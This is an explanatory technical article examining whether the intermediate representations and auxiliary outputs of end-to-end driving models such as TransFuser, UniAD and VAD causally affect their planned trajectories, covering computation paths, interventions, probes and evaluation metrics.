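# Whether intermediate latent representations of end-to-end driving models influence their final outputs

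## What the question asks of a driving model

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn raw sensor data into a plan for the vehicle. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) define these systems as "fully differentiable programs" that output either a plan or low-level control actions. "Fully differentiable" means that a training algorithm can trace an error in the plan back through every layer and adjust all the layers together. The idea dates from 1988, when a small network called ALVINN produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder data.

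The classical alternative to an end-to-end model is a modular pipeline, in which separate programs detect objects, predict their motion and plan a path, each passing the next a defined output such as a bounding box. Someone who wants to know why such a car braked can look at what the modules exchanged. The parts of an end-to-end model exchange arrays of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning, so developers often add side outputs that turn those numbers into something readable, such as a map that labels each pixel as road, car or pedestrian. These maps can be very accurate, but their accuracy doesn't establish whether the vehicle's plan depends on what they show, which is harder to determine.

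### One camera frame, from sensor to plan

Take a car that approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is about to step out. Call the camera frame x. (Most models take several cameras, and some add laser scans or earlier frames.) An encoder E compresses the frame into a latent representation z:

z = E(x)

In many current models, z is a grid of bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, which describes the scene as if from above. In others, it is a set of queries, which are vectors that gather information from the image and carry it to later parts of the network.

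Two things then read z. An auxiliary head D, a small decoder, produces a side output s. According to *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), the usual side tasks are object detection, semantic segmentation (the pixel labelling just described), depth estimation and the prediction of other road users' motion. The planner P produces the vehicle's own future trajectory y, from z together with the ego status e, meaning the car's speed, acceleration, past motion and route command:

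s = D(z)
y = P(z, e)

The side output s does not appear in the formula for y, so deleting D from this generic model after training would not change any plan. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes this as a practical advantage because it saves computing time in the deployed car.

D has its effect during training. The training algorithm minimises the planning error plus a weighted auxiliary-output error, and it uses both terms to adjust the encoder. Labels that mark pedestrians can therefore shape z even though the planner never receives a pedestrian map.

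Real models differ from this sketch. Some pass the decoded s to the planner, and some give the planner access to sensor data that bypasses z. A deep network also has many layers, so the analyst has to choose which layer's output to treat as "the" representation.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

If the segmentation map for the crossing shows the pedestrian in the right place, at least four claims could follow, and each needs different evidence.

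The mildest claim is that z contains information about the pedestrian. A correct map on frames outside the training data is good evidence for this, because D's only input is z. But whether z contains information always depends on the decoder. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) gives an example from a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces actions. When the model's own frozen planner decoded a vector from the first layer, the average error was 8.51 metres. A small adapter, trained to translate that vector into the format of the last layer, cut the error to 3.47 metres, so much of the planning information was already in the first layer in a form the planner could not decode.

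A second claim is that training on the auxiliary task changed z. Testing this requires comparing the model with one trained without the task. Even if the map is perfect, the task may not have changed z, since learning to plan may by itself make the encoder represent pedestrians. The task could also change z and improve driving for reasons unrelated to pedestrians, since extra labels may help the encoder learn better features from limited data.

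Another claim, and the one most people have in mind when they look at the map, is that the planner uses the pedestrian information at run time. A toy model shows how this claim can be false. Let z consist of two numbers, z₁, which encodes the pedestrian, and z₂, which encodes the curve of the lane. Let D return z₁, and let P compute the plan from z₂ and e alone. The pedestrian map is then flawless, but the car drives on as if the crossing were empty, and checking the quality of s would not reveal the problem.

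Finally, one may claim that the planner takes the displayed output as an input, so that it has the form P(z, s, e). One can check this in the code. It neither implies run-time use nor follows from it, because a planner can get pedestrian information directly from z without taking the map as an input, or it can receive the map but have learned weights that give it no effect on the plan.

Authors have long mixed these claims. *Learning End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Guided Auxiliary Supervision* (2018) credits auxiliary tasks with bringing human knowledge into the network and guiding its training, which both concern how z is formed. It also credits them with helping people understand the network's decision-making, which is a claim about P. *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses auxiliary perception outputs to check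 that its model's scene features are plausible. This is a fair test of what the features contain, but it leaves open which of them the planning module relies on.

Researchers on language models faced the same confusion earlier. They trained probes, simple predictors fitted afterwards to a frozen representation, and took a probe's success as a sign that the model needed the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from the representation and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the finding as a lack of correlation between how well a probe could extract a property and how much the task depended on it. Driving models are different networks with different tasks, so the result does not automatically apply to them, but it does mean that researchers cannot assume the correlation.

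### What counts as influence

Influence, in the sense that matters for run-time use, is the expected change in y when one sets z to another value z′ and holds all else fixed:

influence = average over scenes of d( P(z′, e), P(z, e) )

Here d is some measure of the difference between two plans. "All else" covers the trained weights, the ego status, any path that bypasses z and, for planners that sample trajectories, the random draw. Both plans come from the same trained model, so comparing two separately trained models cannot give this number.

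The test is informative about pedestrians when z′ differs from z only in how it represents the pedestrian, with the lane, the other cars and the weather unchanged. Replacing z with the entire representation of a different scene would almost certainly change the plan, because in the generic model z is the only path from the camera to the plan. Any model that reacts to the road at all would pass that test, so the result would be little evidence that the plan depends on the pedestrian.

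*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares two broad ways to attempt this. The first is to erase the information and see whether behaviour changes, which tests whether the model relies on it. The second is to patch in the corresponding part of z from another input and see whether the output shifts accordingly, which tests whether that part is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

A change in the plan after an edit can mislead, because the edited z′ may be unlike anything in the planner's training data, in which case the plan changes because the edit broke something. The standard guard is to remove an equal amount of randomly chosen information and check whether removing the target information does more damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) places this control in a sequence of four questions: whether the information is present,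 whether removing it hurts performance, whether removing it hurts more than random removal, and whether putting it back restores performance. A null result can also mislead, because the planner may hold a second copy of the information that the edit did not reach.

### Measuring a change in the plan

A planned trajectory is a list of future positions, for example one every half second over the next four seconds. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points of two trajectories, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their end points:

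ADE = (1/n) Σ ‖yᵢ − y′ᵢ‖
FDE = ‖yₙ − y′ₙ‖

If an intervention makes a straight four-second plan half a metre per second slower throughout, the two plans are 0.25 metres apart at the first point and 2 metres apart at the last. The average displacement error (ADE) is then about 1.1 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 2 metres.

Most papers use these measures for accuracy, comparing a model's plan with a human driver's recorded path. Comparing the same model's plans before and after an intervention measures influence. Accuracy figures still give a sense of scale. On a dataset of rare and difficult situations, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports an ADE of 1.40 metres for its own planner and 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three competitors, so rival systems differ by about a tenth of a metre.

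A distance shows how far a plan moved but not in which direction, so some experiments report signed changes. *GridDriver* (2026) kept the camera frames and the trained model fixed and edited only a text input. On average, inserting a warning about a pedestrian shortened the three-second plan by 0.48 metres over 2,691 frames, and deleting the explanatory sentence shortened it by 0.10 metres over 5,119 frames. The experiment edited text rather than a latent vector, but the logic is the same, because it changed one thing, held the rest fixed and measured the shift in metres.

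A shift in metres does not show whether the car drives better or worse. Open-loop evaluation compares plans with recorded driving, so the model never experiences the results of its own actions. It also penalises reasonable alternatives. Chen and colleagues give the example of merging into a turning lane, where merging now or slightly later can both be valid, but the recording contains only one of them. In closed-loop evaluation, the model controls the car, usually in a simulator, and its mistakes affect what happens next. Results from the two methods can differ widely. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* cites an experiment with 45 models in which mean squared error correlated only weakly with closed-loop success (r = 0.39), while mean absolute error correlated more strongly, at above 0.6.

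The PDM score sits between the two. It comes from the benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) and takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that scores its own proposals in this way. The model plans once, a simulated controller follows the plan for four seconds, and the other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the car does. The score is

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

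where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. NC and DAC act as gates: a plan that leaves the road scores zero however comfortable it is. As *S2Planner* (2026) points out, the score says nothing about long drives in which other drivers react.

The benchmark's second edition uses an extended version of the score, called EPDMS. It adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and terms for lane keeping and further aspects of comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that EPDMS also waives a penalty where the human driver broke the same rule. The second edition then tests the planner again on synthetic views from places its first plan might have led. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that scores from this two-stage procedure correlate strongly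 with closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator.

Driving scores are a crude way to detect influence. A plan can move half a metre inside a wide lane and keep the same PDM score, while a shift of a few centimetres over the kerb reduces the score to zero. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that z had no effect. Measuring displacement shows whether the plan moved at all, and the scores can then be used to judge whether that movement mattered for driving.

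### Why the matter is still open, and who needs it settled

In their section on interpretability, Chen and colleagues write that many driving models decode their latent features into segmentation, depth or detections, but that most treat these predictions only as auxiliary tasks, "with no explicit impact on final driving decisions". They cite eight such systems, and two others that use the outputs for the final action, but only as an additional safety check.

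The word "explicit" limits the sentence to the claim that the displayed output does not enter the plan. The planner may or may not use the same information in z. The claim also does not apply to every design. The same survey describes planners that score candidate trajectories against predicted occupancy maps, and these clearly use the readable prediction to choose a trajectory.

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review of 84 publications. They write that the reliability of intermediate outputs "is not guaranteed", that such outputs do not necessarily help people understand the system's behaviour, and that they "cannot directly explain the network's decisions". The reviewers base these judgements on the literature, not on an intervention on a driving model. Their review therefore establishes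 that evidence of influence was missing, which is a weaker conclusion than that intermediate outputs have no influence.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) notes that when a model produces reasoning and a trajectory together, it is hard to tell whether good driving comes from the stated reasoning or from other representations learned alongside it. The paper tests whether a planner uses correct scene facts when it receives them.

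Engineers need to know whether a driving model's intermediate representations influence its output before they can trace a failure. If a car did not brake for a pedestrian at a crossing and the auxiliary map also missed the pedestrian, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* suggests that the information may have been absent from the shared representation, so the planner could not have used it either. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since the head that produces the map may have failed to decode information that was there. If the map shows the pedestrian in the right place, then the planner did not use the information, the planner gave it too little weight, or the ego status overrode it. Adding more pedestrian labels would do little to fix any of these problems.

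Developers may offer safety assessors auxiliary outputs as explanations. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists auxiliary information, such as a semantic map of the scene, among the recognised types of explanation for these models, and argues that explanations can contribute to safety analysis. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system explainable if it supplies an explanation as an additional output, which may not reflect the causal chain behind the decision, and traceable if an outside auditor can follow that chain from input to output. An auditor who has to assign responsibility after a collision needs the causal chain, which a segmentation map alone does not supply.

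## Which connections run from the representation to the plan

The easiest test of influence needs no driving data or retraining. An engineer draws the model's computation graph, a diagram of which operations take input from which others, and traces the connections from a value to the planned trajectory. If no path leads from the value to the plan, changing the value cannot change the plan, whatever weights the model has learned. If there is a path, whether the value influences the plan depends on the weights, which the graph does not show.

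Many models have parts that run only during training, and these don't belong in a diagram of how the car drives. Searching for paths with gradients, the derivatives that a training algorithm uses to send errors backwards, can miss connections. A step that picks the best-scoring of several plans, or that turns probabilities into a yes-or-no map, passes back no useful gradient but can still change the plan. A safer method is to overwrite the representation with something very different, run the same frame again and compare the new plan with the original number by number.

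Published designs connect the representation, the auxiliary outputs and the planner in four main ways, and many models mix them.

### Side branches: TransFuser

TransFuser (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) drives in the CARLA simulator from camera images and a LiDAR (laser) scan. It has one encoder branch for each sensor, and attention layers exchange information between the branches at several resolutions. The camera branch ends in a grid of 22 by 5 cells and the LiDAR branch in a grid of 8 by 8. The network averages each grid over all its cells, turns each average into a vector of 512 numbers and adds the two vectors. A small network compresses the sum to 64 numbers. A recurrent network then predicts four waypoints from these numbers and the goal location.

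Four auxiliary heads branch off before the averaging. Two read the camera grid and produce a depth map and a segmentation map with seven classes, one of which is "pedestrian". The other two read the LiDAR grid and produce a road map and a set of vehicle detections. None of these outputs feeds into the waypoints, so erasing the pedestrian from the segmentation map does not change the four waypoints.

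The effect of changing the features depends on where the change is made. An edit to the camera grid can alter both the segmentation map and the waypoints. An edit to the 512-number vector can alter the waypoints but not the map, because the heads read from the grid before it is reduced to that vector. The heads can therefore use local detail, such as the features at the left kerb, while the planner receives only an average over the whole grid. A change to a single cell of the LiDAR grid is divided by 64 in that average. The encoder may have learned to represent positions in a way that survives averaging, but neither the wiring nor a sharp segmentation map shows whether it has.

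### Queries passed from module to module: UniAD and VAD

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built UniAD so that every perception and prediction task would contribute to the plan. Its modules mostly exchange queries instead of finished outputs such as bounding boxes. They start from a 200 by 200 grid of bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, in which each cell is about half a metre wide and described by 256 numbers.

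| Module | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| TrackFormer: detects and tracks road users | BEV features | A query and a position for each road user, and a query for the car itself (the ego query) |
| MapFormer: segments lanes, dividers and crossings | BEV features | Map queries |
| MotionFormer: forecasts movement | Road-user, map and ego queries; BEV features | Motion queries and an updated ego query |
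| OccFormer: forecasts which cells will be occupied | BEV features; road-user queries, positions and motion queries | An occupancy map for each future step |
| Planner | Ego queries from tracking and motion; route command; BEV features | A three-second trajectory, which the occupancy maps then correct |

Information about a pedestrian at a crossing can reach the plan by at least three routes. The planner attends to the BEV features directly. It also receives the ego query, which has interacted with the pedestrian's query inside MotionFormer. The third route is through the occupancy maps, where the pedestrian may appear. A change to the BEV features can affect the plan through all three routes, whereas a change to one query doesn't alter what the planner gets directly from the BEV features.

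The displayed outputs differ from one another in this respect. The segmented map has no path to the plan, because MapFormer hands on its queries and not the picture decoded from them. The position of a detected road user does have a path, since MotionFormer and OccFormer both encode it. The occupancy map has the most direct path of all. Once the network has produced a trajectory τ̂, an optimiser looks for a corrected trajectory τ that minimises

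f(τ) = λ₁·‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ₂·Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

The first term keeps τ close to the original plan. In the second, D is large when a planned point τₜ lies on or near a cell that the occupancy map Oₜ marks as occupied, and it shrinks with distance. Hu and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 5. The optimiser runs only when the model drives, so the same trained model can be tested with and without it, and any difference in the results comes from the correction. At three seconds, the optimiser reduced the collision rate from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent but increased the distance to the human driver's position from 1.76 to 1.81 metres. The decoded occupancy map therefore influences UniAD's final output. The two distances measure how closely the plans match the human's driving, not how far the optimiser moved them. Because the occupancy map is binary, a search for gradients could miss this connection.

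Because the planner has direct access to the BEV features, it can respond to things missing from the displayed detections. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the tracker at first missed a fast car approaching a junction. It also missed a stationary car that was giving way in two consecutive frames. The planner's attention was still high at both cars, which they interpret as a sign of robustness. However, this is a single selected scene, and high attention at a car's location does not establish that the car changed the planned trajectory.

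UniAD's training graph differs from its driving graph. Hu and colleagues first train tracking and mapping, then freeze the image backbone and the BEV encoder while they train all the modules together, including the planner. Planning errors therefore never adjust the BEV features, and the planner has to learn to use the features that perception training formed.

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) follows the same general pattern with fewer connections. It represents lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings as rows of points, and forecasts a set of possible future paths for each agent, meaning any other road user. Map queries and agent queries collect this information from the BEV features. An ego query attends first to the agent queries and then to the map queries. The planning head combines the two resulting versions of the ego query with the route command and, optionally, the ego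 status, an input that doesn't depend on the cameras.

In this design the planner does not attend to the BEV features, so information about a pedestrian can reach it only through an agent query or a map query. *PRISM* (2026) takes VAD as its base model and describes the same path from BEV features through scene queries to an ego query. For closed-loop driving, however, Jiang and colleagues added a second network that recognises traffic lights in a crop of the front camera image, and they passed its image features straight to the planning head. Someone who edited only the agent and map queries of that version would miss this path.

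Jiang and colleagues apply VAD's three "planning constraints" only as training losses, so the trained model never computes them on the road. These constraints are the part of VAD most likely to mislead a reader looking for influence on the plan, because their name suggests a check on the plan as the car drives. They penalise plans that come too close to a predicted road user, come too close to a predicted road boundary, or point away from the direction of the lane. For example, with the published threshold of one metre, a planned point 0.4 metres from the predicted boundary adds 0.6 to the boundary penalty for that time step.

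Deleting a pedestrian's forecast path from VAD's output while the car is driving therefore does not change the plan, because the planner doesn't take the path as input. Moving the pedestrian's predicted position can change the plan, since the attention step encodes the positions of agents and map elements. Changing the agent query, which also produces the forecast path, can change the plan too. Someone looking at a display of both the position and the path can't tell from it that only the position feeds into the planner.

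### Outputs inside a cost function

Some planners generate many candidate trajectories, score each one and follow the one with the best score. When a readable prediction is one of the terms in the score, it affects the plan directly, and its effect is easy to inspect. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020), for example, forecasts which cells around the car other road users will occupy and uses the forecast to score sampled trajectories. Hu and colleagues group it with two later models, MP3 and ST-P3, as planners whose scores combine learned occupancy predictions with hand-written penalties.

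A simple cost of this kind is

J(τ) = 10·Σₜ Oₜ(τₜ) + 0.2·L(τ) + C(τ)

where Oₜ(τₜ) is the predicted probability that the cell the car would enter at time t is occupied, L is the number of metres of progress lost compared with driving on, and C is a penalty for discomfort. The weights here are invented for illustration.

*MP3* (2021) calculates occupancy values by moving probability from cell to cell. Suppose each of two cells beside a crossing may contain a pedestrian. The first is occupied with probability 0.8, and its occupant has a 0.5 chance of moving into a given cell in the car's path. The second is occupied with probability 0.5, and its occupant has a 0.2 chance of moving into that same cell. The chances of an arrival are then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from the first and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from the second. The probability that nobody arrives is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the cell in the car's path gets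 an occupancy of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46.

The planner then chooses between keeping speed and braking, each with four future points. If the car keeps its speed, it enters that cell at the second point, and the occupancies along its path are 0.02, 0.46, 0.10 and 0.02, which add up to 0.60. If it brakes, the occupancies add up to 0.10, but it loses 12 metres of progress and receives a discomfort penalty of 0.6.

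| Cost term | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy (10 × sum) | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Lost progress (0.2 × metres) | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Discomfort | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The car brakes when the occupancy map gives the cell in its path a value of 0.46. If someone edits that value to 0.02, the cost of keeping speed drops to 1.6 and the car drives on, so the map influences the plan through this cost. An edit to 0.30 leaves the cost at 4.4, and the car still brakes, because the choice switches only when the value falls below 0.26. When the planner has few candidate trajectories, a small edit can leave the plan completely unchanged even though the planner uses the edited value in every calculation, so it is worth recording the costs as well as the chosen trajectory.

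The Neural Motion Planner replaces the written formula with a learned one. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, feed LiDAR scans and a detailed map into a shared network that splits into two branches. One branch outputs vehicle detections with forecasts of their motion. The other outputs a cost volume, which is a stack of grids, one for each future time step, that gives every location a cost. The planner samples physically possible trajectories, adds up the costs along each one and picks the lowest total:

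τ* = the sampled τ with the smallest Σₜ cₜ(τₜ)

The cost volume selects the plan, so editing it can change the plan, as in the example. The detections do not appear in the formula, so deleting every box would not change how the car drives. This makes the detection branch a side branch, like TransFuser's heads. Both branches depend on the same features, and editing those features can change the output of either branch. Hu and colleagues point out that designs of this type risk inconsistent results between the two branches. The display could show a clear road where the cost volume holds a high cost, or an obstacle where it holds a low one.

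Zeng and colleagues describe both the detections and the cost volume as interpretable. Detections identify objects but have no effect on the choice of trajectory, while the cost volume determines that choice but doesn't show why a location has a particular cost. A high cost at the crossing could come from a pedestrian, a stop line or a habit of the human drivers whose routes trained the model, since Zeng and colleagues had no labels for the costs and trained the network to prefer the human trajectory to alternatives. An investigator still has to change the features to find out what a high cost depends on.

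*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) applies the same idea to cameras, scoring a thousand template trajectories against a predicted cost map. ST-P3 combines the two approaches. It uses the occupancy predictions that Hu and colleagues mention and, according to *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026), a learned cost volume that connects scene understanding with planning. Erasing a pedestrian from such a model's occupancy map removes only one reason for a high cost, and the learned cost volume may still stop the car.

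### Bottlenecks and named concepts

In the most restrictive design, all information about the scene must pass through a small intermediate representation before it reaches the planner. If that representation consists of named quantities, the model is a concept bottleneck. Zeng and colleagues describe an early driving example by other researchers, in which a network estimates quantities such as the distance to the left lane boundary and to the vehicle in front, and a controller turns them into steering and acceleration. In the notation of the crossing example, the plan is P(s, e), with no separate z. A change to earlier features can affect the plan only if it changes one of the named quantities, which are direct inputs to the planner.

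TransFuser compresses the whole scene into 64 numbers before it predicts waypoints. Any information the planner uses about a pedestrian must pass through those numbers, so an experimenter knows where to intervene. But nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them, so the bottleneck alone doesn't show the experimenter what to look for.

A named quantity can carry information that its name does not describe, a problem called leakage. Suppose that a model passes its planner only the distance to the vehicle ahead, and that developers train the encoder and planner together. The encoder could learn to output the distance in whole metres and add 0.1 when the traffic light is green and 0.6 when it is red. The estimate would always be within a metre of the true distance, so the encoder would look like a decent distance sensor. The planner could learn to stop whenever the decimal part was 0.6. An investigator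 who changed 20.6 to 20.1 would see the car drive through a red light and might wrongly conclude that it was extremely sensitive to half a metre of distance.

Real leakage would more likely be spread across small, correlated errors in many concepts, but two checks still follow from the example. One can round each concept to the precision its name justifies, or replace each estimate with the measured true value. If the car drives worse with the true values, the planner was probably relying on other information in the estimates, although it may also just not have been trained on error-free input.

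The form of the concepts limits how much extra information can leak through them. Ten yes-or-no answers allow only 1,024 combinations, while ten decimal numbers can carry far more information than their names suggest. Adjusting the encoder based on errors in the plan also encourages leakage, because the encoder can reduce those errors by packing other useful information into the named quantities. Zeng and colleagues note that the earlier models they discuss had no such feedback from the planner, and they count this as a drawback because the representation cannot adapt to driving. The lack of feedback also helps keep the concepts limited to what their names describe, but it doesn't fully prevent leakage. An estimator trained only on distance can still make different errors at red lights than at green ones, and the planner can pick up the difference.

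Developers may also pass some unnamed features to the planner alongside the concepts to recover lost performance. This extra path is visible in the graph, and it means the planner receives information beyond the concepts. Similarly, UniAD's planner receives information beyond its tracked objects because it has direct access to the BEV features.

### Checks that veto a finished plan

Detections can affect a car's behavior even when the planner doesn't use them. In such a system, the planner produces a trajectory without the detections, and a separate rule then checks whether that trajectory would hit a detected object. If it would, the rule blocks the trajectory and substitutes another action, such as braking. The detections affect the car's behavior only when the rule intervenes.

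In a small example from Latent TransFuser, the camera-only version of TransFuser, the auxiliary detection head can keep the car from creeping forward after a long stop. Models that learn from recorded driving sometimes stop and never start again, because a stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary for the next moment. Chitta and colleagues therefore make the car creep forward after 55 seconds without movement, at 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, or at most about 6 metres. In the standard version, any laser hit in a small rectangle in front of the car cancels the creeping. The camera-only version has no laser scan, so it cancels the creeping if the detection head finds an object that overlaps the rectangle.

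The head therefore can't change the waypoints, but it can determine whether the car creeps forward. Its training labels cover only vehicles, so a pedestrian in the rectangle would probably not stop the car from creeping, even if the segmentation map showed one clearly. This path lies in the controller code around the neural network, so someone who traced only the network would miss it.

A veto also makes influence harder to measure. The detections have no influence on the trajectory before the check. Their average influence on executed actions in ordinary driving may also be close to zero, because the check rarely intervenes, but when it does, it determines the car's action. An investigator therefore needs the trajectory from before the check, the action after it and a record of when the rule fired. The detection helps explain why the car stopped if the rule fired, but otherwise it does not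 help explain how the planner chose its path. UniAD's occupancy correction falls between a veto and an ordinary planner input, since it also acts on a finished trajectory but shifts it gradually whenever occupied cells are near.

### What a path leaves open

If no path runs from a representation to the plan, the representation cannot influence the plan, provided that the graph of connections is complete. An existing path shows only that influence is possible. In *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewired UniAD so that its planner receives the map, tracking and occupancy queries directly instead of through several intermediate steps. This makes the information easier for the planner to access but doesn't guarantee that the planner uses it. Their work started from PARA-Drive, a study that removed and rearranged UniAD's modules and found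 that plans are more sensitive to some than to others.

The size of a connection is also a poor guide to its influence. UniAD's planner can attend to 40,000 cells of BEV features but may use very few of them in a given scene, while in the worked cost example a single probability decided whether the car braked. Where several paths run in parallel, the graph cannot show which one carries the information, or whether one takes over when another is cut. Two copies of the same model trained on different data have identical graphs, even though they may differ in whether they brake for the pedestrian.

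## What auxiliary tasks and probes can read from the representation

The wiring alone doesn't show whether the model uses its latent representation at run time, so the next step is to look at the numbers inside the trained network. An engineer usually decodes them by feeding the latent representation of the crossing into a small network and checking whether a pedestrian appears in the output. How much a success proves depends on when the engineer trained the small network and how capable it is.

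### How the heads decode shared features

A segmentation head turns a coarse grid of features into an image that labels each pixel with a class. *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical one, built for the CARLA simulator. The encoder reduces a camera image of 384 by 160 pixels to smaller feature maps, and the decoder enlarges these until it has a score for every class at every pixel. Each pixel takes the class with the highest score. During training, a cross-entropy loss penalises the head for giving the correct class a low probability.

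A depth head has a similar structure, but it outputs one number per pixel, the distance to whatever that pixel shows. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true distances. A simulator can produce both kinds of label automatically, because the program that draws the scene already stores the class and distance of everything in it.

Forecasting heads usually work on a grid seen from above. The head in Sun and colleagues' model outputs seven numbers for each cell at each of the next three time steps. One number gives the likelihood that a road user's centre lies in that cell, and the other six describe the exact position, size and heading. For the pedestrian at the crossing, a correct forecast would show a peak in likelihood moving from the kerb onto the road over the three steps. A correct segmentation map of the same frame would show that z holds the pedestrian's outline,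 but not whether it also holds the pedestrian's walking direction.

### Where each error goes during training

A model with all three heads minimises a joint loss:

L = L_plan + λ_seg·L_seg + λ_dep·L_dep + λ_fc·L_fc

Each λ is a weight that the developers choose, often by trial and error. The training algorithm then computes, for every weight in the network, how L would change if that weight changed slightly. The planner's weights have no effect on the maps, so only the planning error adjusts them. The segmentation head's weights have no effect on the plan, so only the segmentation error adjusts them. All the errors meet in the encoder, whose weights θ receive the sum:

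∂L/∂θ = (∂L_plan/∂z + λ_seg·∂L_seg/∂z + λ_dep·∂L_dep/∂z + λ_fc·∂L_fc/∂z) · ∂z/∂θ

| Weights | Planning error | Auxiliary errors | Error of a probe fitted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Adjusts them | Adjust them | No effect |
| Planner | Adjusts them | No effect | No effect |
| Auxiliary head | No effect | Its own error adjusts them | No effect |
| Probe | No effect | No effect | Adjusts them |

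The segmentation error therefore can't train the planner to respond to pedestrians. The planner learns to respond to them only as far as doing so reduces the planning error.

Some designs route the errors differently. *Learning End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Guided Auxiliary Supervision* feeds the auxiliary predictions into the control output, so the control error can adjust the auxiliary heads too. In *Efficient Latent Representations using Multiple Tasks for Autonomous Driving*, Kargar and Kyrki (2020) instead used auxiliary heads to train an encoder before training the driving policy. The encoder compressed a top-down drawing of the traffic scene into 64 numbers. From those numbers, one head redrew the scene, another drew the other vehicles' movement over the next second, and a third drew the car's own movement. Kargar and Kyrki then removed the heads and trained a separate driving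 policy on the 64 numbers, so the policy could use only the information that the heads had caused the encoder to keep.

### Probes fitted to a frozen representation

A probe can have the same form as an auxiliary head, but training it does not change the driving model's weights. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to track how easily a simple classifier could separate image classes at successive layers of a network. A linear probe predicts its target from a weighted sum of the latent values, so it can do little complex computation of its own.

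A probe can't add information to z because its gradient doesn't reach the encoder. A jointly trained auxiliary head can, so if the head detects a pedestrian, z may encode that pedestrian only because of the head's own loss. If a probe detects the pedestrian in a model that was never given pedestrian labels, then learning to drive was enough to make the encoder keep that information.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes in this way on driving policies that receive a list of nearby vehicles and map elements instead of camera images. These policies skip the perception problem, but the method would be the same for a camera model. The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid and trained linear probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also fitted the same kind of probe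 to the raw input and subtracted its score, because a network can't add information about the scene that its input lacks. A positive difference means that training made the future position easier to extract.

The difference was positive, and for policies that imitate recorded drivers, it grew with the amount of training data up to about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. The improvement was much larger for vehicles driving straight ahead than for vehicles turning or reversing. In simulated near-collisions, the correct prediction about the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late to help, even in policies with good overall driving scores. However, a linear probe could have missed an earlier prediction that the network stored in a more complicated form. Jeon and colleagues also edited the representation through their probes to see whether the plan changed.

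### How auxiliary outputs came to count as explanations

Auxiliary heads in driving models come from multi-task learning, where researchers had found that training on related side tasks often improves performance on the main one. The 2018 paper on guided auxiliary supervision applied this idea to about seven hours of human driving in CARLA. Fixed rules converted the simulator's records into labels for 13 "visual affordances", such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or to an approaching pedestrian, and eight "action primitives", such as halting or turning left.

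In the experiments, the auxiliary losses reduced the error of the predicted controls on 10,000 held-out frames and increased the accuracy of the predicted action primitives. The paper also claims greater transparency but doesn't measure it. The claim has some basis in the architecture, since the affordance predictions feed into the control output, but supporting it would have required changing a predicted distance and checking whether the brake command changed.

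In 2021, Ishihara and colleagues trained their segmentation, depth and control outputs together and added a classifier for the state of the traffic light. They measured how often the car completed its route and how often it crossed a red light. They also wrote that "an operator can easily debug the model performance by looking at its predictions", but they did not test this. A test would have been useful in a town absent from the training data, where the car crossed between 4 and 9 per cent of red lights, depending on the type of route. The paper does not report the classifier's predictions at those crossings, so the classifier may have misclassified the lights, or it may have correctly predicted red and the car crossed anyway.

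The design also makes such debugging harder. Each task has its own attention modules, which emphasise the features that the task needs, so the segmentation decoder and the control output work from different sets of refined features. A good segmentation map shows that the shared encoder captured the pedestrian, but the features that reach the control output may no longer represent the pedestrian clearly.

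In 2023, Sun and colleagues came closer to measuring a link between the auxiliary tasks and the plan. In their model, each head multiplies the channels of one shared feature by its own set of learned weights. They compared the planner's weights with those of each auxiliary head using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The similarity was 0.65 for detection and forecasting, 0.62 for the road map, 0.33 for weather and 0.22 for traffic rules. They concluded that the information the model uses for driving is closely related to detection and mapping.

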